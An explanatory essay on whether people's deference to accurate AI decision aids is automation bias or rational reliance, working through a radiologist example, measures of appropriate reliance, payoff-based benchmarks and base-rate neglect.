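# Whether deference to accurate AI is bias or rational reliance

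## What is meant by calling deference a bias

The psychologists Mosier and Skitka introduced the term "automation bias" in the 1990s in research on human error. Much of the early work concerned pilots who relied on a computer's warning, or the absence of one, instead of checking the instruments themselves. Writers on medicine, law and the military now apply the term to people who use an AI aid, a system that gives a prediction or recommendation but leaves the final decision to the person. A person defers to the AI when she adopts its output as her decision, whatever she would have decided alone, and overrides it when she decides against it. People who defer are the ones accused of bias, and that accusation is hard to assess when the AI is right more often than they are.

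Suppose a radiologist uses a scan-reading AI to help her look for tumours. On scans like hers, the AI is right nine times in ten and she is right eight times in ten. The AI marks one scan as clear and she accepts that, but the patient has a tumour. Her report is wrong, but she may not have decided badly, since anyone who relies on the better of two imperfect guides will sometimes make a mistake as a result. It also seems to matter whether she never opened the image, or opened it, saw a shadow that worried her, and let the AI's verdict stand anyway.

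### Three senses of the word

"Bias" can mean no more than a tendency in one direction. In statistics, an estimator's bias is the gap between its average value over many samples and the true value, and the formula for its average squared error shows why a gap of this kind may be worth having:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

Suppose a doctor wants to know what share of a population will catch a disease, and nobody in a sample of five has it. The sample proportion, 0, comes from an unbiased method. A Bayesian who starts with every proportion equally likely estimates 1/7, using a biased method that pulls estimates toward one half. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, show that the biased method has the smaller squared error on average over the possible true proportions. They make a similar point about decisions. Someone reading scans gets better results by leaning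 toward "no tumour" when tumours are rare, or toward "tumour" when missing one does more harm than a needless follow-up, than by leaning toward neither answer.

Philosophers also use "bias" in a neutral sense. *Varieties of Bias* (Johnson 2024) describes a functional account on which a bias is an assumption that settles what the evidence leaves open. For example, the human visual system assumes that light comes from above, so we see a shaded circle on a flat page as a bump or a hollow. The assumption causes an error here but works well almost everywhere else. A radiologist who leans toward the AI's answers is biased in this sense, but saying so does not criticize her.

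The word can also mean a departure from a norm. Johnson contrasts her functional account with that of Thomas Kelly, whose book *Bias* (2022) treats bias as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. Kelly also allows a non-pejorative sense of the word, but Berker's *Comments on Kelly* (2025) argues against positing one. If Berker is right, calling deference a bias is always a criticism of it. For someone who uses an AI aid, the obvious norm is rational choice, which means doing what promises the best result given what one knows. The departure from that norm must also be systematic. Hahn and Harris insist that a charge of harmful bias needs more than proof that a person is sometimes wrong, because the deviation has to hold on average and over a broad range of cases. One missed tumour therefore doesn't show that a radiologist is biased, which depends on how her habit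 of accepting the AI's output performs over many scans.

Finally, a bias can be a fault in the process by which someone reaches an answer, whatever the answer. A review of Kelly's book in Public Discourse (2023) illustrates the difference between process and outcome with a city that, unknown to the investigator, perfectly mirrors the population of the United States. Conclusions about the country drawn from that city alone would be unbiased, but only by luck. A faulty process also departs from a norm, so Kelly's formula can include it. But a person can break a norm about how to gather and weigh evidence while following a norm about which option to choose.

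### Automation bias, misuse and disuse

According to *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), Mosier and Skitka defined automation bias in 1996 as people's tendency to use a cue from the machine as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is an effort-saving rule of thumb. This definition concerns how people reach a decision and contains no reference to error or to the automation's accuracy. A radiologist who never opens the image fits the definition whether the AI is right or wrong. Dzindolet and colleagues add that relying on the aid in this way will often be appropriate.

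Later definitions include the errors that result. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, quote a 1998 paper by Mosier and others that defines automation bias as the errors which result from this replacement. A commission error is following a wrong cue when other available information might contradict it. An omission error is failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Under the 1998 definition, the radiologist is biased only on mornings when her reliance on the AI leads to an error, although she does the same thing every day. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, also tie both kinds of error to imperfect aids, and report that both experts and novices make them and that training and instructions do not prevent them. Policy writing tends to use a third definition. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024),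 in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define automation bias as a tendency to "over-rely" on an automated system. Over-reliance means following the AI more than some standard prescribes, and their definition does not specify the standard.

In the best-known experiment, which Mosier and colleagues ran in 1992, an automated checklist told pilots in a simulated engine fire to shut down the wrong engine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75% of these pilots did so, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. This is good evidence that automation changed how the pilots behaved, but it cannot show that trusting the automated checklist was a bad habit, because the experimenters chose a case where the checklist was wrong.

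In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley established two other terms, "misuse" for overreliance on automation and "disuse" for its neglect or underutilisation. Dzindolet and colleagues add payoff as the standard for judging both. A rational decision maker relies on an aid when doing so maximises gains or minimises losses. Misuse is relying on the aid when ignoring it would have a better payoff, and disuse is the reverse. Bias in this sense is a departure from a norm of rational choice and does not depend on effort, so a person could study every scan for an hour and still be guilty of disuse.

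The measurements do not always match the definition. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants saw some 200 slides of terrain, each for about three quarters of a second, and had to say whether a camouflaged soldier was in the picture. An aid that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time gave its verdict first. The researchers measured misuse as the probability that a participant erred when the aid had erred, which was 0.27, and disuse as the probability of erring when the aid was right, which was 0.13. They concluded that misuse was the more likely failing. But these probabilities do not reflect how often the aid errs, and an accurate aid seldom does. If both figures held for the 90% aid and are treated as plain error rates (a rough reading, since they come from a signal detection analysis), participants would have made 11.7 errors per hundred slides when the aid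 was right (0.9 × 13) and 2.7 when it was wrong (0.1 × 27), or 14.4 in all. Deferring every time would have produced only 10. With the 60% aid, the same arithmetic gives 18.6 errors, far fewer than the 40 that full deference would have produced. Judged by total errors, the same two probabilities would suggest that participants relied too little on the 90% aid and were sensibly wary of the 60% one.

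Another set of their studies fits the payoff definition much better. Participants answered before seeing the aid's answer, and at the end chose whether to earn cafeteria coupons for their own correct answers or for the aid's. Even among those who had learned that the aid had done far better, 81% chose their own.

### A thousand cases

The radiologist's two accuracy figures don't show how often she and the AI are both wrong about the same scan. Suppose they judge the same 1,000 scans, each with two possible answers, and she records her answer before seeing the AI's.

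| | AI right | AI wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human right | 740 | 60 | 800 |
| Human wrong | 160 | 40 | 200 |
| Total | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |

Because there are only two possible answers, she and the AI agree whenever both are wrong, so they disagree in 160 + 60 = 220 cases. She gets 900 right if she always defers and 800 if she ignores the AI, so deference corrects 160 of her errors and introduces 60 new ones. Standards other than the number of right answers would score her differently. The missed tumour is one of the AI's 100 errors, and she would have made 40 of those herself, so nobody can blame the miss on her deference without knowing what she would have answered alone.

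### The argument for deference

The case for accepting the AI's output every time rests on six premises, and each has its own way of failing.

1. The radiologist should choose the policy with the best expected result. This fails if something besides results bears on the choice, such as a duty to the patient to form a judgement of her own.

2. The AI is more accurate than she is. The figure that matters is accuracy on the scans in front of her. If the makers tested the AI on other scanners or on healthier patients, its 90% may not carry over.

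3. She cannot tell when it is wrong. If she could tell perfectly, she would override it in exactly the 60 cases where she alone is right, and reach 960. She does not need to be perfect, though. It is enough to defeat the premise that she can pick out some group of disagreements in which the AI is wrong more often than right.

4. Its errors are no costlier than hers. The table counts every error as one. If the 60 new errors are missed cancers and the 160 repaired ones are mostly false alarms, deference may do more harm than good. In the 2003 Iraq war, Jovchevski and colleagues recall, operators of the Patriot missile system followed its threat classifications and shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three aircrew. A count of correct classifications would not show how much those two errors cost.

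5. The AI serves her ends. An AI that someone has tuned to hold down a hospital's spending might predict very well and still recommend what she has reason not to do.

6. Checking costs more than it gains. A pilot who can look at an engine gauge in a second has little excuse for not looking, however good the checklist. A second full reading of every scan is another matter.

If all six conditions hold, she was not wrong to defer that morning, because deferring is the best policy available to her, even though it sometimes leads to errors like the missed tumour.

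### The argument that the fault lies in the process

Opponents can accept the arithmetic and still object to how the radiologist reached her answer. Jovchevski and colleagues give the fullest version of this view. They define weak automation bias as following the system without consulting accessible evidence against it, and strong automation bias as following it despite having attended to such evidence. Evidence counts as accessible only if someone with the person's expertise could find it with proper effort, so an operator with an impossible workload is not biased in either way. On this account, a radiologist who never opened the image is negligent. They find it more troubling if she saw the shadow and still followed the AI, because she treated its judgement as more authoritative than her own simply because of its source. They argue that this compromises her autonomy and her duty to exercise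 human judgement where the stakes are high.

Some of the evidence cited for calling deference a bias does point to a fault in how people grant trust. In a trust game that Klingbeil and colleagues ran in 2024, participants first judged from a partner's record whether the partner would cooperate. Among those who thought it very likely that the partner would not, 6% of the control group cooperated anyway, compared with 44% of those who received advice to cooperate labelled as coming from an AI. The same kind of advice from an expert had no significant effect. People who respond to the label alone, without knowing the AI's track record, would follow a bad AI as readily as a good one.

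Jovchevski and colleagues' evidence from pathology is weaker. Rosbach and colleagues (2025) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in samples, with and without an AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own assessment with the AI's, which improved accuracy 29 times and overturned a correct assessment 38 times. Jovchevski and colleagues count the 38 as automation bias and leave out the other 29. But if the bias lies in how the experts reasoned, the result of a switch should not determine whether it was biased, and the tally doesn't show that they reasoned differently in the two groups. The tally suits the payoff standard better, but it is incomplete because it omits cases in which an expert kept a wrong estimate when the AI was correct.

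They also describe a loan officer who tentatively judges an applicant creditworthy but then defers to an AI's high-risk label because the AI has generally done well. He knows that the AI's data underrepresent people with irregular gig-economy incomes, and the applicant's income is irregular. Deferring is surely a mistake here, but a defender of deference can agree, because the defense assumes that the officer could not tell that the AI is unreliable in this sort of case, and he had a way to tell.

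The two sides disagree less than the word "bias" suggests. Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deference can be rational, particularly where a system reliably and significantly outperforms people at tasks they cannot verify or that would take unreasonably long to verify. The two sides still disagree about the radiologist who saw the shadow, cannot tell whether this is one of the cases the AI gets wrong, and accepts its verdict because she has compared its record with her own. She sought out and weighed evidence, but the evidence that decided the matter was about the AI, not the scan. A critic who calls her biased has to explain why vigilance about the AI's record cannot replace vigilance about the patient's image.

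## Standards for judging reliance

Anyone who says the radiologist relies too much on her AI needs a standard for how much reliance is right. Researchers who study AI-assisted decisions use at least four. Under the correctness standard, she should accept the AI's advice when it is correct and reject it when it is wrong. Under the matching standard, she should follow the AI about as often as it is accurate. Under the strategy standard, her way of deciding should make sense given what she could know at the time. Under the payoff standard, she should decide in whatever way gives the best expected result.

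The same habit can meet some of these standards and fail others. The radiologist and the AI are both right on 740 of her 1,000 scans. They disagree on 220, and of these the AI gets 160 right and she gets 60 right.

### Accepting advice exactly when it is correct

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, hold that because AI advice is imperfect, people have to rely on it when it is correct and turn it down when it is not. They score this with two ratios, meant for experiments in which a participant answers alone, sees the AI's answer and then answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

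relative AI reliance (RAIR) = wrong first answers that she corrects after correct advice ÷ all wrong first answers on which the AI was right

relative self-reliance (RSR) = right first answers that she keeps after wrong advice ÷ all right first answers on which the AI was wrong

A perfect user scores 1 on both. Neither ratio includes cases where she and the AI were both right or both wrong at the start, so she gets no credit for following advice she already agreed with. For the radiologist the denominators are 160 and 60, which gives a simple formula for her results:

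right answers = 740 + 160 × RAIR + 60 × RSR

If she always defers, her RAIR is 1, her RSR is 0, and she gets 900 scans right. On the correctness standard, she has over-relied 60 times, once for each scan that the AI got wrong and she would have got right alone.

Suppose she can pick out some of the cases where the AI is likely to be wrong. Eighty of the disagreements are about scans blurred by the patient moving, and she is right about 48 of them. If she overrides the AI on blurred scans and defers on the rest, she gains 48 right answers and loses 32, which brings her total to 916 right answers.

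| What she does when they disagree | Share of disagreements in which she follows the AI | RAIR | RSR | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always keeps her own answer | 0% | 0 | 1 | 800 |
| Follows the AI in a random 90% | 90% | 0.9 | 0.1 | 890 |
| Always defers | 100% | 1 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides on blurred scans only | 64% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 916 |
| Chooses perfectly | 73% | 1 | 1 | 960 |

Reading the two ratios side by side can mislead. A radiologist who scored 0.7 on each would look better balanced than one who always defers, and she would have some ability to tell good advice from bad. But she would get only 894 scans right (740 + 112 + 42), six fewer than if she had always deferred. Correct advice she needs is much more common than wrong advice she could resist, so she would lose more correct answers by rejecting good advice than she would gain by rejecting bad advice.

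When one score combines cases where the AI is right with cases where it is wrong, people can raise their score by following a mostly correct AI more often in both, without getting better at spotting its errors. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, participants overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% of the time with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the gain as evidence that explanations help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

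### Following the AI as often as it is accurate

Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian reasoning for overcoming over-reliance in AI-assisted decision making*, describe the matching standard as widely accepted. Under this standard, if an AI is accurate 80% of the time, an expert should rely on its suggestion in around 80% of cases. This would be good calibration if it were about confidence, since someone who has only the AI's track record to go on should be 80% confident in its answer. But being 80% confident in each answer doesn't mean she should reject one answer in five.

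Suppose the radiologist can't tell which disagreements the AI is right about, and follows her 90% accurate AI in a random 90% of them. She overrides it 22 times. On average she is right in 6 of those cases and the AI is right in 16, so she ends up with 890 right answers instead of the 900 she would get by always following it. If she instead followed it in a random 73% of disagreements, to match its accuracy in those cases (160 out of 220), she would get about 873. Psychologists call this kind of mistake probability matching. A person who knows that a light comes on at the left seven times in ten, and guesses "left" seven times in ten, will be right 58% of the time, compared with 70% if she always guessed "left".

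A radiologist can do better by choosing her 22 overrides skillfully. She gets 922 scans right if she overrides only where the AI is wrong, and 878 if she overrides only where it is right. Her reliance rate is 90% in both cases, so it is a poor measure of how well she uses the AI.

The standard also fails if "cases" means all 1,000 scans. A radiologist who chose perfectly would agree with the AI on 940 of them, because she shares 40 of its errors. That is more than 90%, so she would count as over-relying even though she made no avoidable mistake.

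Mikhaylova and colleagues concede that the right overall rate of reliance may not improve outcomes, since people also need to know when to accept a suggestion. They add that the approach depends on accuracy, which may be impossible to check for evaluative judgements or predictions about the distant future. In those cases, they would check whether the person's reasoning departs from the norms of logic, probability theory or rational choice.

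### Judging the strategy instead of the outcome

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) calls the correctness standard "outcome-graded reliance" and makes two objections to it. The first is that the standard depends on hindsight, because people can't know whether their reliance was appropriate until they see the result. The paper asks whether it was inappropriate to see the best doctor in the world if the treatment went badly. The second objection concerns two loan applications with identical features, on which the AI gives the same advice. One borrower repays and the other defaults. By the correctness standard, the loan officer should have followed the AI in one case and rejected its advice in the other, although he had no information that distinguished them.

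They also describe a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If she is unsure of an answer, she should obviously go with the AI. If this turns out to be the AI's one error in 100,000, then by the correctness standard she has over-relied on it, but it would be strange to tell her to do anything different next time.

Fok and Weld prefer "strategy-graded reliance". On this standard, a person relies appropriately if she accepts the AI's recommendation when she can expect the AI to do better than she would, and rejects it otherwise. The radiologist who always defers meets this standard if the two track records are all she has to go on.

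The verdict on someone's reliance can change when they know more. Fok and Weld list several kinds of information that could affect the expectation. An experienced photographer knows that a camera's automatic exposure tends to fail in snow, and overrides it there. Someone who knows that an AI almost never raises a false alarm can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones closely. A radiologist who knows about the blurred scans should stop deferring to the AI on them. The loan officer who knew that his AI had poor data on irregular incomes also fails this standard, regardless of how the loan turned out.

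It is less clear whose expectation counts. Fok and Weld note that a team's performance may drop if the person misjudges her own accuracy relative to the AI's. A radiologist who wrongly believes she is more accurate than the AI, and overrides it whenever they disagree, is following the rule by her own estimate. If that were enough, her overconfidence would justify her overrides, so the standard seems to require the expectation her evidence supports rather than the one she holds. People could still disagree about what evidence she had and what evidence she should have sought.

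The hindsight objection has limits too. It is a good reason not to blame the radiologist for any one of the 60 errors, but it is no reason to stop counting them. For example, researchers could only discover that she is usually right about blurred scans by checking past answers against the truth. Fok and Weld themselves recommend judging human-AI teams by overall performance, which researchers also measure after the fact.

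They also have a reason for preferring overall performance that does not depend on hindsight. Suppose Avery can classify images with 80% accuracy and Blake with 50%. Both work with an AI that is right only 10% of the time but lets them verify its answers, so each accepts the AI's answer when it is right and otherwise works alone. Avery will be right 82% of the time (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8) and Blake 55%. Despite this difference, both rely on the AI almost perfectly by the correctness standard.

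### Maximising expected payoff

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts from a contradiction in how researchers interpret their results. In many experiments, people with an AI aid do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests under-reliance, since they would have done better by following the AI more. Yet most of their errors come from accepting the AI's wrong advice, which counts as over-reliance under the correctness standard.

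The radiologist who follows the AI in a random 90% of disagreements is in this position. She scores 890, ten below the AI alone. Of her avoidable errors, 54 come from accepting wrong advice and 16 from rejecting correct advice. Trusting the AI less would lower her score if she still chose her overrides at random, though a researcher who looked at those two numbers might recommend it.

To resolve the contradiction, Guo and colleagues separate how often a person follows the AI from how well she chooses when to follow it. They treat the final decision as a choice between the AI's recommendation and the decision she would have made alone. Her reliance level is the probability that she chooses the AI's recommendation, given that the two differ. They exclude cases where the two agree because it is impossible to tell which one she followed.

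They then compare her with an ideal decision maker who knows how the features of a case, the two recommendations and the truth tend to go together. The *rational baseline* is the ideal decision maker's highest expected payoff from following the same party in every case. With one point per right answer, that is 900, the better of 900 and 800. The *rational benchmark* is the ideal decision maker's expected payoff from looking at each case and choosing the recommendation with the higher expected payoff. If blur is the only useful cue, the benchmark is 916, and the ideal decision maker follows the AI in 140 of the 220 disagreements, or 64%. Guo and colleagues define this as the appropriate reliance level, so following the AI more often is over-reliance and following it less often is under-reliance. The gap between benchmark and baseline, here 16, is the *value of rational complementation*, the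 most that combining the two recommendations can add.

The last step is to imagine an ideal decision maker who has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real person does but can choose the cases. Her payoff splits the real person's shortfall into two parts:

reliance loss = (benchmark − payoff of the ideal decision maker at the person's reliance level) ÷ value of complementation

discrimination loss = (payoff of the ideal decision maker at the person's reliance level − the person's actual payoff) ÷ value of complementation

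At a reliance level of 90%, the ideal decision maker would use all 22 overrides on blurred scans and expect 904.4 right answers. The radiologist who overrides at random therefore loses 11.6 right answers by following the AI too often and another 14.4 by overriding it in the wrong places. Dividing these by 16 gives a reliance loss of 0.73 and a discrimination loss of 0.90. The radiologist who always defers has a reliance loss of 1 and no discrimination loss. By the payoff standard, she also over-relies, but she loses 16 scans rather than 60.

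Now remove the cue, so that blurred scans are like any others. The benchmark falls to 900 and the appropriate reliance level rises to 100%. Always deferring is now the best possible policy, and the radiologist who follows the AI in a random 90% of disagreements is under-relying. Her behaviour and her errors are the same as before. Whether she follows the AI too much or too little depends on whether the scans contain anything that would help her choose, which a count of her errors cannot show. (The value of complementation is now zero, so the two ratios have no meaning and the payoffs have to be compared directly.)

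Under the payoff standard, the right choice also depends on how bad each error is. Suppose that the AI calls a scan clear, the radiologist suspects a tumour, and the AI is right in 70% of such disagreements. If a missed tumour is ten times as bad as a needless follow-up, deferring has an expected loss of 3 (0.3 × 10) and overriding 0.7 (0.7 × 1), so she should override the AI even though it is probably right. Fok and Weld say that the best strategy is to rely on whoever is most likely to be correct, which here would mean deferring to the AI.

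### Three experiments scored again

Guo and colleagues applied their framework to three published experiments, and in each case learned something that the original analysis had missed.

In a 2019 experiment by Lai and Tan, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with varying amounts of help from an AI. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the results and found that participants fell short of the rational baseline in every condition where they saw the AI's prediction. The benchmark was only slightly above the baseline, so even an ideal decision maker would have gained little from consulting the participants' own judgements. Because always deferring to the AI was close to the best possible strategy, Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was a poor test of complementary performance, in which a person and an AI together do better than either alone.

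They also found that telling participants the AI's accuracy led to a smaller discrimination loss than showing them a heatmap explanation, with about the same reliance loss. They attribute this to the accuracy figure helping people work out when the AI was the better judge. That is a little puzzling, since the figure was the same for every review, but it may have helped people weigh the AI against their own confidence, which varies from review to review.

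In an experiment published in 2021, Bansal and colleagues gave participants questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, along with answers from an AI about as accurate as the participants. The human-AI teams did better than either alone. Explanations made no significant difference, and Bansal and colleagues suspected that this was because explanations led people to over-rely on the AI. The reanalysis partly supports them, since participants did follow the AI more often than the ideal decision maker would have, but this lowered their performance very little. Nearly all of their shortfall from the ideal was discrimination loss, which means that they accepted the AI's answers on the wrong questions, so trusting the AI less in general would have helped very little.

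In the third experiment, by Fogliato and colleagues in 2021, participants predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested. Some saw the AI's assessment from the start, and others made their own prediction first. The original analysis found no clear difference in accuracy between the groups. Guo and colleagues found a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss among those who predicted first. Predicting first seems to have brought people closer to the right rate of following the AI without making them any better at choosing when to follow it. Although the two losses can be separated in theory, Guo and colleagues expect that most attempts to reduce one will affect the other.

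### Limits of the payoff standard

The ideal decision maker knows the joint distribution, which is how often each combination of case features, recommendations and true answers occurs. An experimenter can estimate this from thousands of scored answers, but a practicing radiologist cannot. If nobody has told her that blurred scans confuse the AI and she has had no chance to notice, she falls 16 short of the benchmark without making any mistake in reasoning. The shortfall measures what better information could have gained her. To call her irrational, one would have to show that she already had that information.

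Estimating the benchmark can also reintroduce hindsight. When every case is different, as with free text, no one can observe how often the AI is right about identical cases. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower bound. The upper bound treats the sample as if it were the whole population, which in effect gives the ideal decision maker every answer in advance when no case repeats. In the radiologist example, this would raise the benchmark from 916 to 960, the same as under the correctness standard. The lower bound groups similar cases together. Guo and colleagues used the upper bound in their main analysis of the three experiments and report that their conclusions also held with the grouped cases.

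Real people aren't limited to choosing between two recommendations either. If a pathologist estimates that 40% of the cells in a sample are tumour cells, the AI estimates 60% and the truth is 50%, she can average the two estimates and be exactly right, while choosing either one would leave her ten percentage points off. Guo and colleagues acknowledge this problem for answers on a continuous scale. It can also arise on a multiple-choice test, because a participant who sees that the AI disagrees with her may look again and find that a third answer is correct. She could then, in principle, score above a benchmark that is supposed to be the maximum.

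Comparison with an ideal decision maker also ignores the time and effort that attention takes, so a radiologist who skips an hour-long search that would have corrected one error still falls short of the ideal.

### What current experiments measure

Most experiments use some version of the correctness standard. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that used objective measures of appropriate reliance. They sorted ten into a "traditional" view, which compares the final decision with the correctness of the advice, and ten into an "appropriateness" view, which uses the two ratios from Schemmer and colleagues. The other two took a "dominance" view, based on whether the AI's influence on the person helped or harmed the decision.

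These views disagree even about the radiologist who always defers. On the traditional view, she over-relies 100 times, once for each wrong answer she accepts, including the 40 she would have got wrong anyway. The appropriateness view excludes those 40, leaving 60. On the dominance view, she over-relies 220 times: 60 cases of "detrimental over-reliance" and 160 of "beneficial over-reliance", where the AI corrected her. A reader told only that a study found over-reliance can't tell which of these it counted.

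The percentages also differ. Mikhaylova and colleagues say the most common measure of over-reliance is the share of all cases in which a person accepts a wrong suggestion, which would be 10% for her. Raees and Papangelis's formula divides the number of right answers she abandoned by the number of disagreements, which gives 27%. Her RSR of 0 means she accepted wrong advice in 100% of the cases where her own answer was right.

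Sixteen of the 22 studies also reported the accuracy of final decisions, which measures results. None of the measures listed in the review compares people's payoff with what a rational user could have achieved with the same information. Raees and Papangelis consider someone who accepts everything a highly accurate system suggests and performs better as a result, but they write that "this is not appropriate, as users are merely complying with the system". They are objecting to how the person decides. RAIR and RSR can't support that objection because they are calculated only from the person's first answer, the advice and the final answer. A radiologist who carefully compared her own track record with the system's before deferring would get the same scores as one who deferred without thinking about it.

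Twenty of the 22 studies had participants answer alone before they saw the AI's advice. Guo and colleagues also assume that the person has her own view, since otherwise there is no disagreement for her to resolve. But Mosier and Skitka worried about people who use the machine's cue instead of looking for themselves. An experiment that requires everyone to answer first cannot show how often radiologists accept the AI's answer without opening the image.

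## Base rates and the evidential weight of an AI's output

A radiologist who accepts the AI's answer without opening the image is relying on that answer alone. How much the radiologist can infer about the patient from it depends on both how accurate the AI is and how common tumours are.

### What a flag is worth

Suppose she works for a screening programme in which 1% of patients have a tumour. That 1% is the base rate, or how common a condition is in the relevant population before anyone examines a particular case. The AI flags 90% of the scans that contain a tumour (its true-positive rate, also known as sensitivity or recall) and 10% of the scans that don't (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 patients, 10 have a tumour, and the AI flags 9 of them. It also flags 99 of the 990 patients who don't have one. So 9 of the 108 flagged patients, or 8.3%, have a tumour.

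Bayes' rule gives the same result for any set of figures:

P(tumour | flag) = (true-positive rate × base rate) ÷ [true-positive rate × base rate + false-positive rate × (1 − base rate)]

The probability that a flagged patient has the condition is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8%. The AI is right about 900 of the 1,000 patients, so it is 90% accurate, but eleven out of twelve flags are false alarms. A system that cleared everyone would be 99% accurate, because only 10 of the 1,000 patients have the condition.

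The rule is easier to use with odds. The likelihood ratio of a flag is how many times more probable a flag is if there is a tumour than if there isn't, which here is 90 ÷ 10 = 9. Multiplying the odds of a tumour before the flag by this ratio gives the odds after it, so they go from 1:99 to 1:11. A flag is strong evidence, since it makes a tumour about eight times as probable, but that probability was very low to begin with. With the same AI and other base rates, the probability of a tumour after a flag is very different.

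| Base rate | Chance of a tumour after a flag | Chance of a tumour after a clear result |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.3% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) cites the standard example of breast cancer screening, where a mammogram catches 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women. If 1% of the women screened have cancer, only about 7% of those who test positive have it. Physicians asked for this probability often give the test's sensitivity instead.

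### Over-reliance as base-rate neglect

Mikhaylova and colleagues argue that many cases of over-reliance on AI are examples of base-rate neglect. They borrow an example from Daniel Kahneman, in which a recruiter predicts from an impressive CV that a new manager will stay for three years, without checking how many managers in that field stay that long. A person who relies on an AI makes the same mistake if she treats the system's reliability as the probability that its answer is true.

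She can do this by treating "tumour" and "no tumour" as equally likely before she sees the AI's output, or by confusing the chance of a flag given a tumour with the chance of a tumour given a flag. With the screening AI, either mistake would lead her to estimate a 90% chance of a tumour. With the mammography figures, the first would give 89% and the second 80%.

In a later paper, *Supporting Bayesian Reasoning to Mitigate Over-Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, Mikhaylova, Turchi and colleagues (2026) reanalyse an experiment on forensic decisions and conclude that the error may arise from case to case instead of being a stable tendency of certain people. They also suggest that making an AI more accurate could make over-reliance worse. The screening example shows one way this could happen. If the AI's true-positive rate rises from 90% to 99% and its false-positive rate stays at 10%,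 the chance that a flagged patient has a tumour rises only from 8.3% to 9.1%. Someone who mistakes the true-positive rate for that chance will raise their estimate from 90% to 99%, moving it further from the correct figure.

Base-rate neglect explains well why people believe false alarms, but it doesn't explain everything that critics call over-reliance. Someone who ignores the base rate will also trust the AI too little when it clears a patient. She will think there is a 10% chance that it missed a tumour, when the real chance is about 0.1%. In this programme the AI clears 892 patients and flags 108, so she would trust it too little more often than too much. The theory also doesn't fit the case of the pilots who shut down the wrong engine on a checklist's advice very well. They failed to check the instruments, which would have given them evidence about that particular engine, and knowing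 how often engines catch fire would not have helped them much.

Knowing the probability of cancer doesn't settle what to do. An 8.3% chance may be ample reason for a second scan, so a radiologist who follows up every flag may be acting sensibly even if they are wrong about how likely a flagged patient is to have cancer.

### Counting the base rate twice

A figure of 90% can also be the probability that a particular patient has a tumour. Suppose the AI displays a probability beside each scan, and nine in ten of the screened patients to whom it gives 90% do have a tumour. That probability is calibrated for this population, so it already accounts for how rare tumours are. A radiologist who has learned about base-rate neglect might still multiply the AI's odds of 9:1 by the base-rate odds of 1:99 and get 8.3%. That was the right answer for a flag from an AI with a 90% true-positive rate, but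 here it would lead her to doubt that a patient has a tumour when the patient very probably does.

To avoid both mistakes, she needs to know what the number measures. A true-positive rate is the share of patients with tumours whom the AI flags, while a calibrated probability is the share of patients given that number who have tumours. A "confidence" score may be neither. Mikhaylova and colleagues note that it usually comes from the last layer of a neural network and that people commonly interpret it as a probability. That interpretation is justified only if someone has checked the score against outcomes.

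The radiologist also needs to know which patients the AI is calibrated for. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration relative to a way of grouping cases. A predictor is calibrated if the probability it gives a case equals the average probability in that case's group. If 1% of screened patients have a tumour, an AI that gave every patient a 1% chance would be perfectly calibrated for the population as a whole, but useless for telling patients apart. A better AI may be calibrated for groups of patients with similar scans and still have no information about their families. If the radiologist knows that a patient's mother and sister both had the disease, she has reason to go above the AI's figure, unless its inputs already include family history, in which case she would be counting it twice.

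Finally, she needs to know how common tumours were among the cases on which the developers calibrated the AI. If that differs from the base rate where she works, she can correct the AI's figure:

local odds = AI's odds × (local base-rate odds ÷ base-rate odds in the developers' data)

If the two base rates are the same, the fraction is 1 and she should leave the output unchanged. In a programme where the base rate is 1%, an output of 90% means a tumour probability of about 45% if the developers' data had a base rate of 10%, and 8.3% if half of their cases had tumours. Multiplying the output's odds by the local base-rate odds is right only in the second case, because the base-rate odds in the developers' data are then 1.

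*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) examines this problem across 30 medical imaging tasks and proposes adjusting a trained system using an estimate of how common the condition is locally. The method assumes that the proportions of sick and healthy patients have changed but that the images within each group look the same. This may be false. If a cancer hospital sees larger tumours than a screening programme does, an AI developed at the hospital may miss more tumours in screening, and correcting for the base rate won't fix that.

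An experiment by von Felten and colleagues shows that it can be hard to say which base rate people should use. They asked 46 participants to decide from lists of symptoms whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, first alone and then with an AI's advice. One AI had learned from equal numbers of each disease, and the other from data with far too many dengue cases. The instructions described dengue as very rare. Advice from the dengue-heavy AI doubled the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold, compared with advice from the balanced one. Over time, they also chose dengue more often before seeing the dengue-heavy AI's advice on each case. Yet they mostly resisted this AI, correcting an average of 12% of their wrong answers when its advice was right, compared with 55% for the balanced AI.

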